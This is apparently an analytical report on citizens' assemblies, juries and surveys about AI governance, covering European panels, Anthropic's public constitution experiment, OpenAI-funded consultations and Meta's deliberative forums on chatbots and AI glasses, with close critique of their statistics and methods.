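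Choosing members for a public deliberation on autonomous weapons would be harder than for one on driverless cars. Everyone in the Leicester workshops could be hit by a driverless car, so they were weighing risks to themselves as well as to others. Citizens of a country that plans to use autonomous weapons abroad would mostly be weighing their own soldiers' safety against the lives of people in another country. A lottery limited to those citizens would exclude the people abroad whose lives are at stake.

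## What do people ask of governments and of the companies that build the most capable AI?

Panels that considered AI as a whole asked governments to keep people in charge of important decisions and to have someone other than the developers check the systems. They asked for few outright bans. When frontier AI companies have consulted the public or paid others to do so, the questions have mostly been about how a chatbot should answer its users. The most direct question about AI that people can no longer control came from a survey whose respondents did not meet to discuss it.

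### Four panels on AI in general

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland held a four-day citizens' assembly at EPFL, a federal technology institute in Lausanne. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports their 20 proposals. The organisers had written to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 completed a survey about AI and 177 were willing to attend. They picked the 40 by a lottery weighted for age, sex, education and political views.

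Belgium's government brought 60 people together for three weekends in early 2024, while the country held the EU Council presidency. The Belgian presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), sets out the panel's nine "key messages". The organisers kept descriptions of how AI works out of the discussions because they considered the members' expertise "social and human, not technological". Members of such a panel are poorly placed to judge whether a developer could lose control of a model, though they can judge when they want a doctor to decide.

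The People's Panel on AI was much smaller. Its organisers planned for 12 randomly selected people to spend the first week of November 2023 at the AI Fringe, a series of events alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit, according to *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) by Hopkins Van Mil (HVM). The agency later ran the Cambridgeshire dialogue.

The National Youth Council of Ireland ran six juries of eight people each, aged 12 to 22. Each jury spent a day in Dublin on one topic, such as chatbots or jobs, according to *Irish Young People Decode AI* (Murray, 2026). The council chose the jurors by lottery from young people who had answered an open call, so they were probably more interested in AI than most people their age.

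Organisations with a stake in AI supplied some of the information participants received. An EPFL professor who helped organise the Swiss assembly also gave its introductory lecture, and the members later asked for lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL as one possible recipient. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people can't easily notice what a lecture leaves out. Microsoft Ireland's technology officer wrote briefing papers for most of the Irish juries. The jury on AI laws still concluded that technology companies should not lead the debate about regulating AI.

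AI can also help to run assemblies on other subjects. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) describes how Euiyoung Kim, a professor at Seoul National University, brought together 50 randomly chosen residents of a Seoul district to discuss climate policy, with AI sorting and summarising other citizens' comments for them. Because AI was not the topic, the assembly is not evidence of what Koreans want from it.

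### Keeping people in control

The Swiss members summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master". They did not want AI to make decisions in their place, and they called for limits on how far it can decide autonomously. This demand appears in the preamble to their proposals, which draws on members' remarks at the end of the assembly. They did not turn it into a proposal, so they never had to settle which decisions the limits would cover or who would enforce them. The organisers published no vote counts.

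Members of the Belgian panel more specifically wanted people to be involved throughout a decision and able to explain it or intervene, not just to have the last word. They thought this especially important for high-risk decisions, such as diagnoses and loans, and when organisations use AI on people without their explicit consent.

This goes further than requiring approval before action. A bank employee who only approves loan decisions at the end sees a recommendation and perhaps a score. If the system has misread an applicant's income, the employee may not notice, and won't be able to tell the applicant why the bank turned her down. An employee who had checked the data at the start could catch the error and explain the decision. The bank would save less time, though, and the panel did not discuss how much efficiency it would give up.

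In medicine, the Belgian members ruled out letting AI prescribe medication or make decisions by itself. They acknowledged that both doctors and AI make mistakes, but preferred a human to make the final decision because people can be held accountable. The panel approved all nine messages almost unanimously. One member agreed with the message about human control but abstained because he felt he had been unable to contribute much to the debate.

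The Irish jury on chatbots was strictest about health. Its members wanted chatbots to give no mental or physical health advice and to refer users to health services immediately. They also said chatbots have no place in Ireland's youth mental health system. Some knew people who had turned to a chatbot because they couldn't find help nearby. A ban on health advice would remove that option without providing the missing help, so its success would depend on Ireland having enough services to refer people to.

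Two of the Irish juries also objected to companies adding AI features to apps without asking users. The chatbot jury wanted a right to switch the features off, while the jury on laws wanted them to stay off until the user switches them on. Only the second rule would keep the features off for people who never open their settings.

### Who should check the systems

The Swiss assembly proposed a federal office to define and carry out AI policy, and an independent body to audit whether AI meets ethical standards. The Belgian panel suggested giving the EU the power to inspect developers' training data and to force companies to withdraw systems that break European rules.

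The Irish jury on laws was concerned that companies assess the risks of their own products under the EU's AI Act, and wanted impartial bodies to assess them instead. It also asked for regular independent audits and for companies to be liable for the information their systems give people. One of its examples was a government chatbot for immigration questions, which carried a disclaimer that the department accepted no responsibility for errors. The jurors wanted the EU to adopt a proposed AI liability directive, which the EU withdrew in October 2025.

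The same jury wanted regulators to assess AI tools by their intended use, so that a chatbot meant to give legal advice would face stricter rules than an ordinary one. This works well for a product with one purpose but is harder to apply to frontier AI, because the same model might help one user with a tenancy dispute and others with writing software or a poem.

Independent checks are also popular with a much larger group. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey of 3,610 registered American voters by the Program for Public Consultation. Respondents read a briefing on each proposal and considered arguments for and against it before giving their final recommendation. Experts on both sides had reviewed the text. But respondents answered without group discussion and came from panels of people who had signed up for online surveys.

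| Proposal | Support | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI must pass a government-run test before use | 81% | 76% | 88% |
| The government can audit AI already in use | 77% | 74% | 82% |
| Companies must tell the government how they trained the AI | 72% | 67% | 81% |
| A new federal agency for AI | 74% | 68% | 81% |

The first two proposals were about AI that makes important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or food stamps. The test would check for illegal behaviour, bias, weak security and departures from professional best practice. The 81% figure therefore doesn't measure support for testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. People who want a test for loan software might well want one for a more powerful system too, but the survey did not include that question.

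### Bans and pauses

The panels mostly preferred rules to bans. Two of the Irish juries considered and opposed a ban on AI for children or teenagers, but both wanted stricter rules, with separate ones for children under 12. The Swiss members wanted everyone to be free to choose whether to use AI, and did not propose banning any kind of system.

American voters were more willing to ban particular uses of AI. In the survey that Kull and colleagues report, 84% would ban political campaigns from using deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) in advertisements, and 86% would ban distributing pornographic deepfakes without the consent of the person shown.

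After reading the arguments, 81% of the survey's respondents, including 77% of Republicans, wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning weapons that fire on targets autonomously. Under the treaty, AI could still find and lock onto a target, but a person would have to decide whether to fire, which is step two on the ladder of autonomy. A UN agency would inspect member countries' weapons.

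The Belgian panel accepted more autonomy in war than this treaty would. Its members could accept a machine making the decision if people intervene at the input stage and control the data it uses. A commander could then define the targets and the area, and let the weapon choose when to fire. They insisted that humans remain responsible for any mistakes. They also thought AI might hit targets more accurately, or even decide against entering a conflict, because it has no emotions.

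The panel's passage on weapons is limited evidence from a mini-public on a subject where campaigners mostly cite polls. It is only a few sentences long, and it fits badly with the panel's own demand that people be involved throughout a decision. Members voted on the whole message about human control, so nobody knows how many would have supported the part about weapons separately.

Of the four panels, only the Irish jury on the environment asked for a pause. It wanted Ireland to keep a moratorium on new data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI, until the country had safeguards to keep them within its emissions targets. The jurors considered data centres important to the economy and did not oppose building more. A long moratorium might slow AI development a little, but the jurors weren't trying to hold back more capable models.

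### Writing principles for a chatbot

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write the principles for training a language model. Anthropic's staff put together the list of principles, called a constitution, that the company normally uses to train its Claude models. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how a constitution from the public replaced it for this model. Participants voted on one another's ideas but did not discuss them face to face, so this was a structured consultation.

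The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. The organisers supplied 21 example statements to start the voting.

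Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, which left 275. They also removed demands that a constitution could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because the chatbot had no way to report anything. An AI agent with access to email could, so the same statement today would raise the question of how far an agent should act without its user's permission.

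The organisers then had to choose which statements to use. Polis sorted participants into two groups who tended to vote alike, and each statement received a score:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

A statement supported by 95% of one group and 40% of the other scores only 0.38, even if the first group is so large that most participants agree with it. The organisers included statements that scored at least 0.723. This threshold is demanding, since a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72 and falls just short.

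*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still amounts to a kind of majority rule. The score partly addresses this, because a large group cannot outvote a small one that disagrees with it. But it protects a minority only if the software identifies that minority as a group. If one person in ten in each of two groups objected to a statement, the statement would still score 0.81 and pass easily.

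The public had little influence on the cut-off. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and the organisers worked down the ranking until they also had 95, partly because they expected training to go more smoothly with a constitution of similar length. They then merged overlapping statements and reworded the results as instructions, which produced 75 principles. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

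During training, the model writes two responses to the same prompt, the principles determine which is better, and the model becomes more likely to give that kind of response. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. They kept everything else the same, so any difference in behaviour must have come from the principles.

#### What the public wanted

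The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to disabled people, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

Three of the principles deal with human control. The model should choose the response that is least likely to "control, rule, or lead humans", the one less likely to threaten or eradicate humanity, and the one that most respects human autonomy. The first and third came from participants. The second combined a participant's statement with one of the organisers' examples, adapted from Anthropic's constitution, so it is weaker evidence that people raised the danger unprompted.

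The organisers' examples also included "The AI should be obedient to the user." No similar statement appears among the 75 principles, so it evidently scored below the cut-off. Participants agreed that AI should not rule people without agreeing that it should do whatever its user wants. These positions are compatible, since an obedient AI could help one person control others.

#### What changed in the model

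The two models scored almost the same on tests of knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model was less biased on all nine social characteristics in a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists consider it real, while the standard model refused to answer.

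People who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the standard model scored 22 points higher on a scale like the one used to rank chess players, which means people would prefer it about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues' table labels this score "harmfulness", which would reverse the result if correct, but the difference is barely statistically significant either way.

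None of these tests measured whether the model followed its principles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had still not studied how closely models trained in this way follow a particular principle. A good test of the principle about controlling people would have to put a model in a situation where it could gain power over someone and see what it did. A chatbot that writes modestly about its role might behave differently as an agent with access to a company's servers.

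The public also did not decide what should happen when principles conflict. Under one principle, the model should choose the response that is "as helpful to the user as possible"; under another, it should choose the response least likely to cause harm. These can conflict when a user asks how much of a medicine is dangerous, because the user might be a careful parent or someone planning an overdose. The organisers left such trade-offs to the model, although they thought people would need to be much more involved in resolving them.

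### What OpenAI's grants paid for

In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, funded ten teams through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme to test ways of giving the public a say over AI. Konya and colleagues used their collective dialogues to write guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccines. Each set took about two weeks and cost roughly $10,000 in recruitment.

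For each topic, 250 to 300 Americans took part in the first dialogue, another 250 to 300 commented on the revised draft, and 1,000 voted on the final version. To find common ground, the software ranked each answer by its support in the demographic group that liked it least.

The medical guidelines received 75% support, those on war 81% and those on vaccines 78%. Support was at least 70% in every group the researchers compared by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. One clause barred assistants from diagnosing fatal conditions, except to urge someone to call the emergency services. Another barred them from creating material that looks like credible news about a conflict.

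Support is high partly because the method builds guidelines from statements that people already agree on. If Americans were evenly split on whether an assistant should tell users which side started a war, no clause on this would survive the ranking, but the assistant would still have to respond when users asked. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process does not directly handle issues where no consensus exists but someone must decide.

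*Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes a second, more open project, in which participants set the agenda. It was run by the think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese civic technology group vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation. About 1,000 people joined an international group, a youth group or a Taiwanese group. They proposed and voted on statements in Polis, and language models sorted the arguments into themes. The organisers then sent a divisive question back for a second round and passed the results to OpenAI.

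The international group was far from representative of the public. The organisers recruited through social media, newsletters and professional contacts. About half its members lived in the UK, half worked in or around AI and roughly 65% were men.

These participants agreed on most general statements. At least 70% agreed on 307 of the 389 statements about priorities for governing AI, such as requiring transparency. But when the youth group discussed whether AI should adapt its answers to local culture and law, only two of 51 statements reached 70% agreement. For example, 144 people thought AI tools in very religious countries should reflect those traditions in their answers, and 106 disagreed. The groups had different members, so the change of question may not explain the whole difference.

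The youth group voted 102 to 36 for a statement that AI should not make decisions in situations that involve an ethical dilemma. This would be a very broad limit if companies applied it literally. It could cover a driverless car that must either brake hard or swerve towards a cyclist, when there is no time to consult a person.

### Who should govern AI

People disagree about whether AI needs a world authority. The People's Panel put a global governing body that includes citizens first in its list of recommendations (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). The Belgian panel wanted the EU to lead negotiations on global agreements, including basic rules for AI in armed conflict. Its members suggested starting with willing countries, as the landmine treaty did, so that reluctant ones could not delay the rest.

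The international group in *Recursive Public* agreed on a permanent global forum for AI regulation but rejected a global agency with authority over AI development. Devine and colleagues included statements with as few as six votes in this part of their analysis, so the consensus may rest on a few people. Many participants also worked with AI, and a global agency might have regulated their own work.

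When EPFL surveyed the Swiss public before its assembly, 31% thought the national government should have the main responsibility for governing AI. Only 7% chose international organisations and 6% technology companies, while 27% did not know. Respondents could pick only one answer, so someone who chose the national government may still want it to sign a treaty.

Kull and colleagues asked specifically about the most powerful systems. Their survey described a treaty under which countries would agree on regulations for large-scale AI programs, with three goals:

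1. People can always shut the programs down if they get out of control.
2. Security is strong enough to protect them from hackers and misuse.
3. They do not cause major unintended problems.

Respondents considered a treaty under which an international agency would inspect countries' AI projects to check that they were following the regulations. They read that some experts fear AI could become uncontrollable and cause massive harm, and that others consider this unrealistic and unsupported by evidence. After reading this, 77% wanted the United States to work towards such a treaty, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats.

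This conflicts with the result from *Recursive Public* less than it seems to. People could reasonably support an inspector who checks that a system has a working off switch but oppose an authority that supervises all AI development, because the inspector has much less power.

### Which frontier questions have people answered?

The table lists the questions from these processes that most directly concern frontier AI. Of its sources, only the People's Panel is a mini-public.

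| Question | Who answered | Kind of evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What principles should a chatbot follow? | 1,002 Americans (Huang and colleagues) | Structured consultation | 75 principles, three of them on human control |
| How should assistants handle medicine, war and vaccines? | 1,500 to 1,600 Americans per topic (Konya and colleagues) | Structured consultation | 75% to 81% supported the guidelines |
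| Should answers vary with local culture? | 327 young people in several countries (Devine and colleagues) | Structured consultation | Divided |
| How worrying is AI that becomes too powerful or uncontrollable? | 734 Swiss residents (EPFL AI Center) | Ordinary poll | 63% very or extremely concerned |
| Should a treaty ensure that people can shut down large-scale AI? | 3,610 American voters (Kull and colleagues) | Informed survey, no group discussion | 77% in favour |
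| What should governments and industry do about AI? | About 12 people in England (Davies) | Mini-public | A global governing body, among other things |

None of these processes covered whether governments should limit how capable AI may become, whether developers should pause training, or whether AI should be allowed to help build its own successors. The treaty question comes closest, but it combines a shutdown requirement with security rules and international inspections. Someone who wanted the shutdown requirement but distrusted international agencies had to accept or reject all three together. The question also concerned whether the United States should pursue a treaty, not whether American companies should hold back if other countries refused to sign.

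It would be more useful for organisers to ask separately whether people support a shutdown requirement by itself, with international inspections, and if it applied only in their own country. If support fell from 77% to 40% on the last question, that would show that many people support the requirement only if other countries accept it too.

Participants may not raise these questions unprompted, even when the danger worries them. When respondents to the Swiss survey chose up to two priorities for AI policy, about 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, and about 12% chose the economy. But the assembly, which set its own themes, chose the role of the state, education and access, work, labelling what humans and AI create, and responsible use.

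Something similar happened in Ireland, where applicants to the youth juries voted on the juries' topics. "Experimental AIs & Testing" received 25 votes and jobs received 107, so no jury discussed experimental AI. Organisers who want to know what the public thinks about pausing frontier AI will probably have to put the question on the agenda themselves.

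## How does deliberation change views, and how far can the change be trusted?

The 319 Americans at the 2025 Meta forum on AI glasses became more positive about AI in general but more opposed to AI that acts on its own. The share who thought AI has a positive impact on their lives rose from 38.2% to 47.2%, while opposition to glasses that decide by themselves what to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Both changes are probably real, but the rise in opposition is smaller than it looks. The organisers have not published the comparison that would show how much the discussions contributed to either change.

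### Warmer towards AI, stricter about control

The table shows Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab data on American participants' answers about three versions of the glasses, before and after the forum. The remaining participants chose the middle of the scale.

| The glasses... | Oppose | Support | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| decide alone what to record | 54.7% → 72.7% | 18.2% → 16.0% | 13.3% → 3.9% |
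| ask permission before recording | 29.4% → 32.9% | 41.3% → 46.0% | 14.9% → 4.4% |
| record only on command | 8.5% → 3.4% | 72.5% → 85.5% | 10.0% → 1.9% |

People can become both more hopeful about AI and more opposed to its autonomy, because AI can be useful without being autonomous. A participant might learn that AI glasses can read text aloud to someone with poor sight, and so expect more good from AI. She might then hear that glasses that are always on would film people who never agreed to it. Glasses that work only on command could still read text aloud, so she can support the glasses and still oppose having them always on.

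Some participants certainly held both views by the end. If 47.2% were favourable towards AI and 72.7% opposed the autonomous glasses, at least a fifth of them must have done both:

47.2% + 72.7% − 100% = 19.9%

The published figures do not show how many people moved in both directions.

Participants also became more supportive of rules. Opposition to having no rules for AI glasses in public rose from 47.9% to 64.5%, and support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 62.7% to 80.4%.

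The forum's Indian half, with 261 participants, moved the same way from a very different starting point. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), the share with a favourable view of AI rose from 77.7% to 82.3%. But support for the autonomous glasses, the most autonomous version, fell from 52.5% to 39.4% and opposition rose from 30.1% to 51.8%, so the majority switched from support to opposition. (The lab's text gives the final support figure as 29.4%, but the answers add up to 100% only with 39.4%.)

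### Ten samples, ten rises

The lab combined three questions about AI's impact on everyday life, personal life and work into one measure of favourable views. The table shows the results for ten national samples from three Meta forums.

| Year | Country | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
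| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.7 |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9.0 |

Favourable views also rose in the Indian half of the glasses forum, making an eleventh rise. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if views were as likely to fall as to rise, even ten rises out of ten would happen only about once in a thousand times. But the forums shared a sponsor, an academic partner and a format, and something in the format could have produced the rise every time. We can't rule that out from the table, because the lab gives no figures for how the control groups' favourable views changed.

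The forums have not made the wider public more favourable to AI. American participants began at 49.8% in 2023 and 38.2% in 2025. Even after their discussions, the 2025 participants were less favourable, at 47.2%, than the 2023 participants had been before theirs. The samples were different people, and the 2023 forum was about chatbots, which may explain part of the gap. The lab's text appears to contain two errors. It gives the fall between the two final figures as 9.7 points, when 54.4 minus 47.2 is 7.2, and it attributes the 2025 figure to the separate forum on AI agents that Meta and other companies held that month.

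About 60% of participants in the 2023 forum had already used ChatGPT or something similar. Chang and colleagues found that users and non-users mostly agreed and changed their views in the same directions, though non-users were generally more cautious, and that the gaps between them usually narrowed. The widest gaps were in the United States, where users were 20 to 30 percentage points more in favour of letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships. Discussion narrowed this difference only slightly. In Brazil, one gap grew because non-users withdrew their support for chatbots that might offend people.

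The forum also led many participants to try a chatbot for the first time. The share of American participants who had used one rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two surveys, which means roughly three in ten non-users tried one. CDDRL reports a similar rise at the 2024 forum, from nearly 70% to 84% in Turkey. Some participants may therefore have become more positive about AI because they tried it, rather than because of what they heard in the discussions.

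### The "don't know" problem

Before the glasses forum, 13.3% of Americans had no opinion on the autonomous version. Afterwards only 3.9% said "don't know". When people stop saying "don't know", opposition and support can both rise without anyone changing sides, so it helps to look only at those who gave an opinion:

before: 54.7 ÷ (100 − 13.3) = 63.1% opposed

after: 72.7 ÷ (100 − 3.9) = 75.7% opposed

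Among people with an opinion, opposition rose by 12.6 points rather than 18. In this group, support for recording on command rose by 6.6 points rather than 13, and support for the autonomous glasses fell by 4.3 points rather than 2.2.

The 18-point figure still correctly describes how much the opposed share of all participants grew, and Fishkin designed the method partly to replace non-opinions with opinions. But it is misleading to read the figure as 18 in every 100 people changing their minds.

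The figures do set a minimum for how many people moved from support or the middle to opposition. If everyone who had opposed the autonomous glasses still did, and everyone who had said "don't know" joined them, 68.0% of participants would be opposed. The other 4.7% who ended up opposed, about 15 people, must have moved from support or the middle. The true number could be much higher, but the published totals don't show whether it was.

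The Indian figures are more convincing on this point. Only 3.0% of participants began without an opinion, so at least 18.7% of all participants, or about 49 people, must have moved from support or the middle to opposition.

The lab does not report "don't know" answers for its measure of favourable views, so outsiders cannot recalculate the rise from 38.2% to 47.2% for only those with an opinion. A related question suggests this would matter. The share of Americans who thought AI glasses would help them do what they want in daily life rose by 5.3 points overall, but only about 3 points among those with an opinion.

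### What the control group can show

The lab surveyed a control group before and after the forum, but its American report compares the controls with the participants only beforehand. The two groups were similar in age, gender, education and where they lived. They also rated the proposals similarly, except for two that the controls disliked slightly less. Both were about letting the AI assistant decide how people may use the glasses.

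This comparison shows that the participants were not unusual among the people the organisers surveyed. Together with the second survey, it supports the claim that a fairly ordinary group of volunteers changed their answers by more than chance would explain, but not the claim that the forum caused the change. A news story about someone secretly filming strangers with AI glasses, for example, could have changed the answers of participants and controls equally. The controls also took the second survey, so the lab could settle the matter by publishing their answers.

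In the 2023 forum, American support for chatbots using past conversations without notice also fell in the control group, by nearly two-fifths as much as among those who deliberated. If the glasses result shrank in the same proportion, the 12.6-point change would become about 8 points. This is only an illustration, since the two forums asked about different things.

The 2023 forum had no detectable effect on views of most proposals. Chang and colleagues compared changes among participants and controls on 36 proposals and found significant differences on four in the United States, seven in Brazil, eight in Germany and eleven in Spain. Testing 36 proposals at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two false positives per country by chance, so the four American results are fairly weak evidence of a general effect, while the eleven Spanish results are much stronger evidence. The American comparison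 could also have missed small effects because it had only 238 controls at the end.

Chang and colleagues argue that unchanged opinions also deserve attention, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. This argument is good for many purposes. A government that wants to know what informed people think should look at the final percentages, whether or not they changed. It needs the control group only to learn what effect the discussion had.

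### What participants learned

After the glasses forum, most American participants (78.7%) could say what frontier AI is, and the share who knew what it means for a language model to hallucinate, or produce false information, rose from 38.4% to 55.0%. But only 13.4% could say what kind of data language models use, up from 12.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. That question may have been harder because it seems to have had more than one right answer.

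This gap in knowledge affects some of the forum's questions more than others. People can decide whether they want a stranger's glasses filming them without knowing how a model learns. But the forum also asked them to consider sharing their own data in exchange for better products, and to judge whether that is fair, they need some idea of what data companies use.

Better knowledge also can't fully explain why opinions changed. At an event about AI wearables, the share of Indian participants who could pick the best description of the technology fell from 35.2% to 33.4%. Yet they changed their views of the glasses more than American participants did. They may have responded to arguments about privacy, which a test of definitions doesn't measure, or they may have followed the mood of the discussion.

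In 2023, as participants correctly answered more questions with a single right answer, they gave fewer "don't know" answers. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that participants were mostly learning new facts rather than correcting false beliefs. A forum might therefore teach less to people who arrive with firm but mistaken beliefs.

### Who agrees to take part

Most people who hear about a forum don't attend. For the 2023 forum, YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in four countries, and about a third said they were interested. The organisers invited 3,974 of them, and 1,545 took part, which is 9.4% of those interviewed.

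Weighting can correct for age, gender and education, but not for whatever makes someone willing to spend hours discussing AI. The control group doesn't correct for this either, because the organisers drew it from the same interested third. Comparing the two groups can show how a forum affects people who volunteer, but the other two-thirds might have reacted differently. Attending also takes more commitment than answering a second survey. Of the people invited to the 2023 forum, 38.9% took part, while 73.8% of the controls completed their part, so the two groups may have differed in motivation by the end even if the organisers had split them at random.

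The Indian sample at the glasses forum resembled the national population less closely, although the lab calls it representative. Of the participants, 61.8% were men, about 45% were graduates and only 17.6% lived in rural areas, where most Indians live. Participants were also somewhat better educated than the controls.

A forum run by AI may put off the people whose doubts about AI it most needs to hear. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a February 2025 study in which 1,850 Germans each read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a public discussion, such as summarising arguments or keeping order. Three tasks were assigned to AI and three to humans, and participants said how interested they would be in taking part. Assigning a task to AI lowered interest by 0.30 points, against an overall average of about 4. This effect is small, but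 it was larger among people who saw AI as risky. The estimated drop was about 0.47 points for people whose perception of AI's risks was one standard deviation above average, and about 0.13 for those one standard deviation below. People who saw large benefits in AI showed no such reluctance.

The respondents were reacting to descriptions of an AI moderator, and some might have changed their minds after trying one. But people also decide whether to join a forum before trying it. If sceptics stay away, the forum's results will overstate how favourable the public is to AI, both before and after the discussion.

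### Briefings and sponsors

Participants' conclusions depend partly on what the organisers tell them. At the glasses forum, an advisory committee vetted the briefing materials and supplied many of the experts who answered questions. If the committee overlooked an argument, the experts might well have overlooked it too.

Some evidence suggests that the direction of change doesn't depend on one particular briefing. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, including the 2023 Meta forum, and had 4,088 people chat about them with one of six AI models. The conversations averaged about ten minutes. Opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the deliberative polls, on both the Meta questions and the political ones. There was no such effect in a control group that chatted about travel.

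The people in this experiment had no briefing from the lab and no panel of experts, yet their views moved in similar directions to the other group's. This suggests that both groups were responding to arguments that anyone looking into the subject would come across. However, many of the Meta questions were about how chatbots should behave, and chatbots are not neutral sources on that. The models could also share the briefing writers' blind spots. As Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, experts cannot be neutral when they choose what to put in a briefing.

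Meta had an interest in the outcome of the glasses forum because its product teams work on wearables. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* (2026) lists as a guiding question how expectations of privacy will evolve "as Wearables become more ubiquitous", which presupposes that they will. Participants could rate proposals for how the glasses should record and who should set the rules, but none of these proposals would have kept AI glasses out of public places altogether.

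Still, Meta is unlikely to have steered the result toward 72.7% opposition to the most autonomous version. Other findings are more favorable to the company. After the discussions, 67.9% of American participants supported letting people decide for themselves how to use AI glasses in public, while 38.9% supported letting governments decide.

Sponsors also choose which findings to emphasise. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), Meta's announcement of the 2023 results, lists the rise in favourable views first. It then credits the deliberations with increasing agreement that chatbots may use past conversations if people are informed. Compared with the control groups, however, agreement rose significantly only in Spain, and the American difference was zero. Support for a stronger version, in which users can also delete their history, rose significantly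 in three of the four countries. The announcement omits the largest American change relative to the controls, a fall in support for using past conversations without telling anyone.

Like Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned deliberative projects. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) describes them. Readers can guard against selective summaries by checking the full results tables, if the company publishes them. The tables don't settle whether a company should have the authority to set the question.

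### AI moderators

Software moderated the small groups at the glasses forum. Over 90% of participants in each country agreed that the software gave everyone the chance to take part. But 20% of American participants and 50.9% of Indian participants agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

These answers don't prove that the software was biased. It moved groups through the arguments for and against each proposal, so a participant who had just made a strong case might feel steered when it turned to the other side. Some of the gap between the countries may also come from cultural differences in how readily people agree with survey statements. Even so, half the participants in one country gave these answers, which is too many to ignore.

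The lab could check whether people who felt steered changed their views more than others. A better test would assign some groups to human moderators and others to software, with the same briefing and experts, and compare the results.

### What a jury of 24 can estimate

Even a perfectly run random selection produces some error, and in a small group the error is large. Suppose that a jury of 24 votes 18 to 6 for a condition, such as requiring approval before an AI agent makes a payment. That is 75% of the jury. To find the range of public support that fits this vote, a statistician asks two questions:

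- How low could public support be before 18 or more votes out of 24 became very unlikely (a 2.5% chance)? The answer is about 53%.
- How high could it be before 18 or fewer votes became equally unlikely? The answer is about 90%.

The vote is therefore consistent with anything from a bare majority to near-unanimity among the public. It is the narrowest result that rules out an evenly divided public by this standard; a vote of 17 to 7 would not. By comparison, if the 319 Americans at the glasses forum were a random sample, their 72.7% opposition would have a margin of error of about 5 points.

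These calculations treat each vote as independent, which is realistic only before the jurors start talking. One persuasive juror can move several others, so a jury without that person might vote differently. Juries can differ even after hearing the same evidence, as the two British juries did in 2019 over AI in hiring. Running several juries is the only way to measure this variation.

A jury is much better at finding out which concerns exist. If one person in ten would raise a particular objection, the chance that a random jury of 24 includes at least one of them is

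1 − 0.9²⁴ ≈ 92%

The chance falls to about 21% for an objection that one person in a hundred holds. A commissioning body can therefore rely on a jury to raise most of the widely shared concerns and some rare ones, then run a larger survey to estimate how many people share each one.

### Does discussion push people to extremes?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction its members already leaned. If most members of a group dislike a proposal, they will mostly hear arguments against it, and the undecided may also want to fit in. Psychologists call this group polarisation. It would be a serious problem for mini-publics, because their conclusions would exaggerate what people thought when they arrived.

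In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five major issues at an event called America in One Room. By contrast with the previous findings, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants' policy views became much less polarised and their hostility towards the other party fell sharply. Hewitt and colleagues also found that the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank across the four polls they used, by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Chats with AI models did not narrow the gap, which suggests that talking to people from the other party has an effect that talking to a chatbot lacks.

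These findings don't fully answer Sunstein, because two parties can move closer together while the whole group moves towards one end of the scale. The American results on AI glasses resemble what Sunstein predicts. Participants rated 27 proposals about recording and about who should set the rules, and their average rating changed significantly on 12 of them. On ten of those, it moved further in the direction it already leaned.

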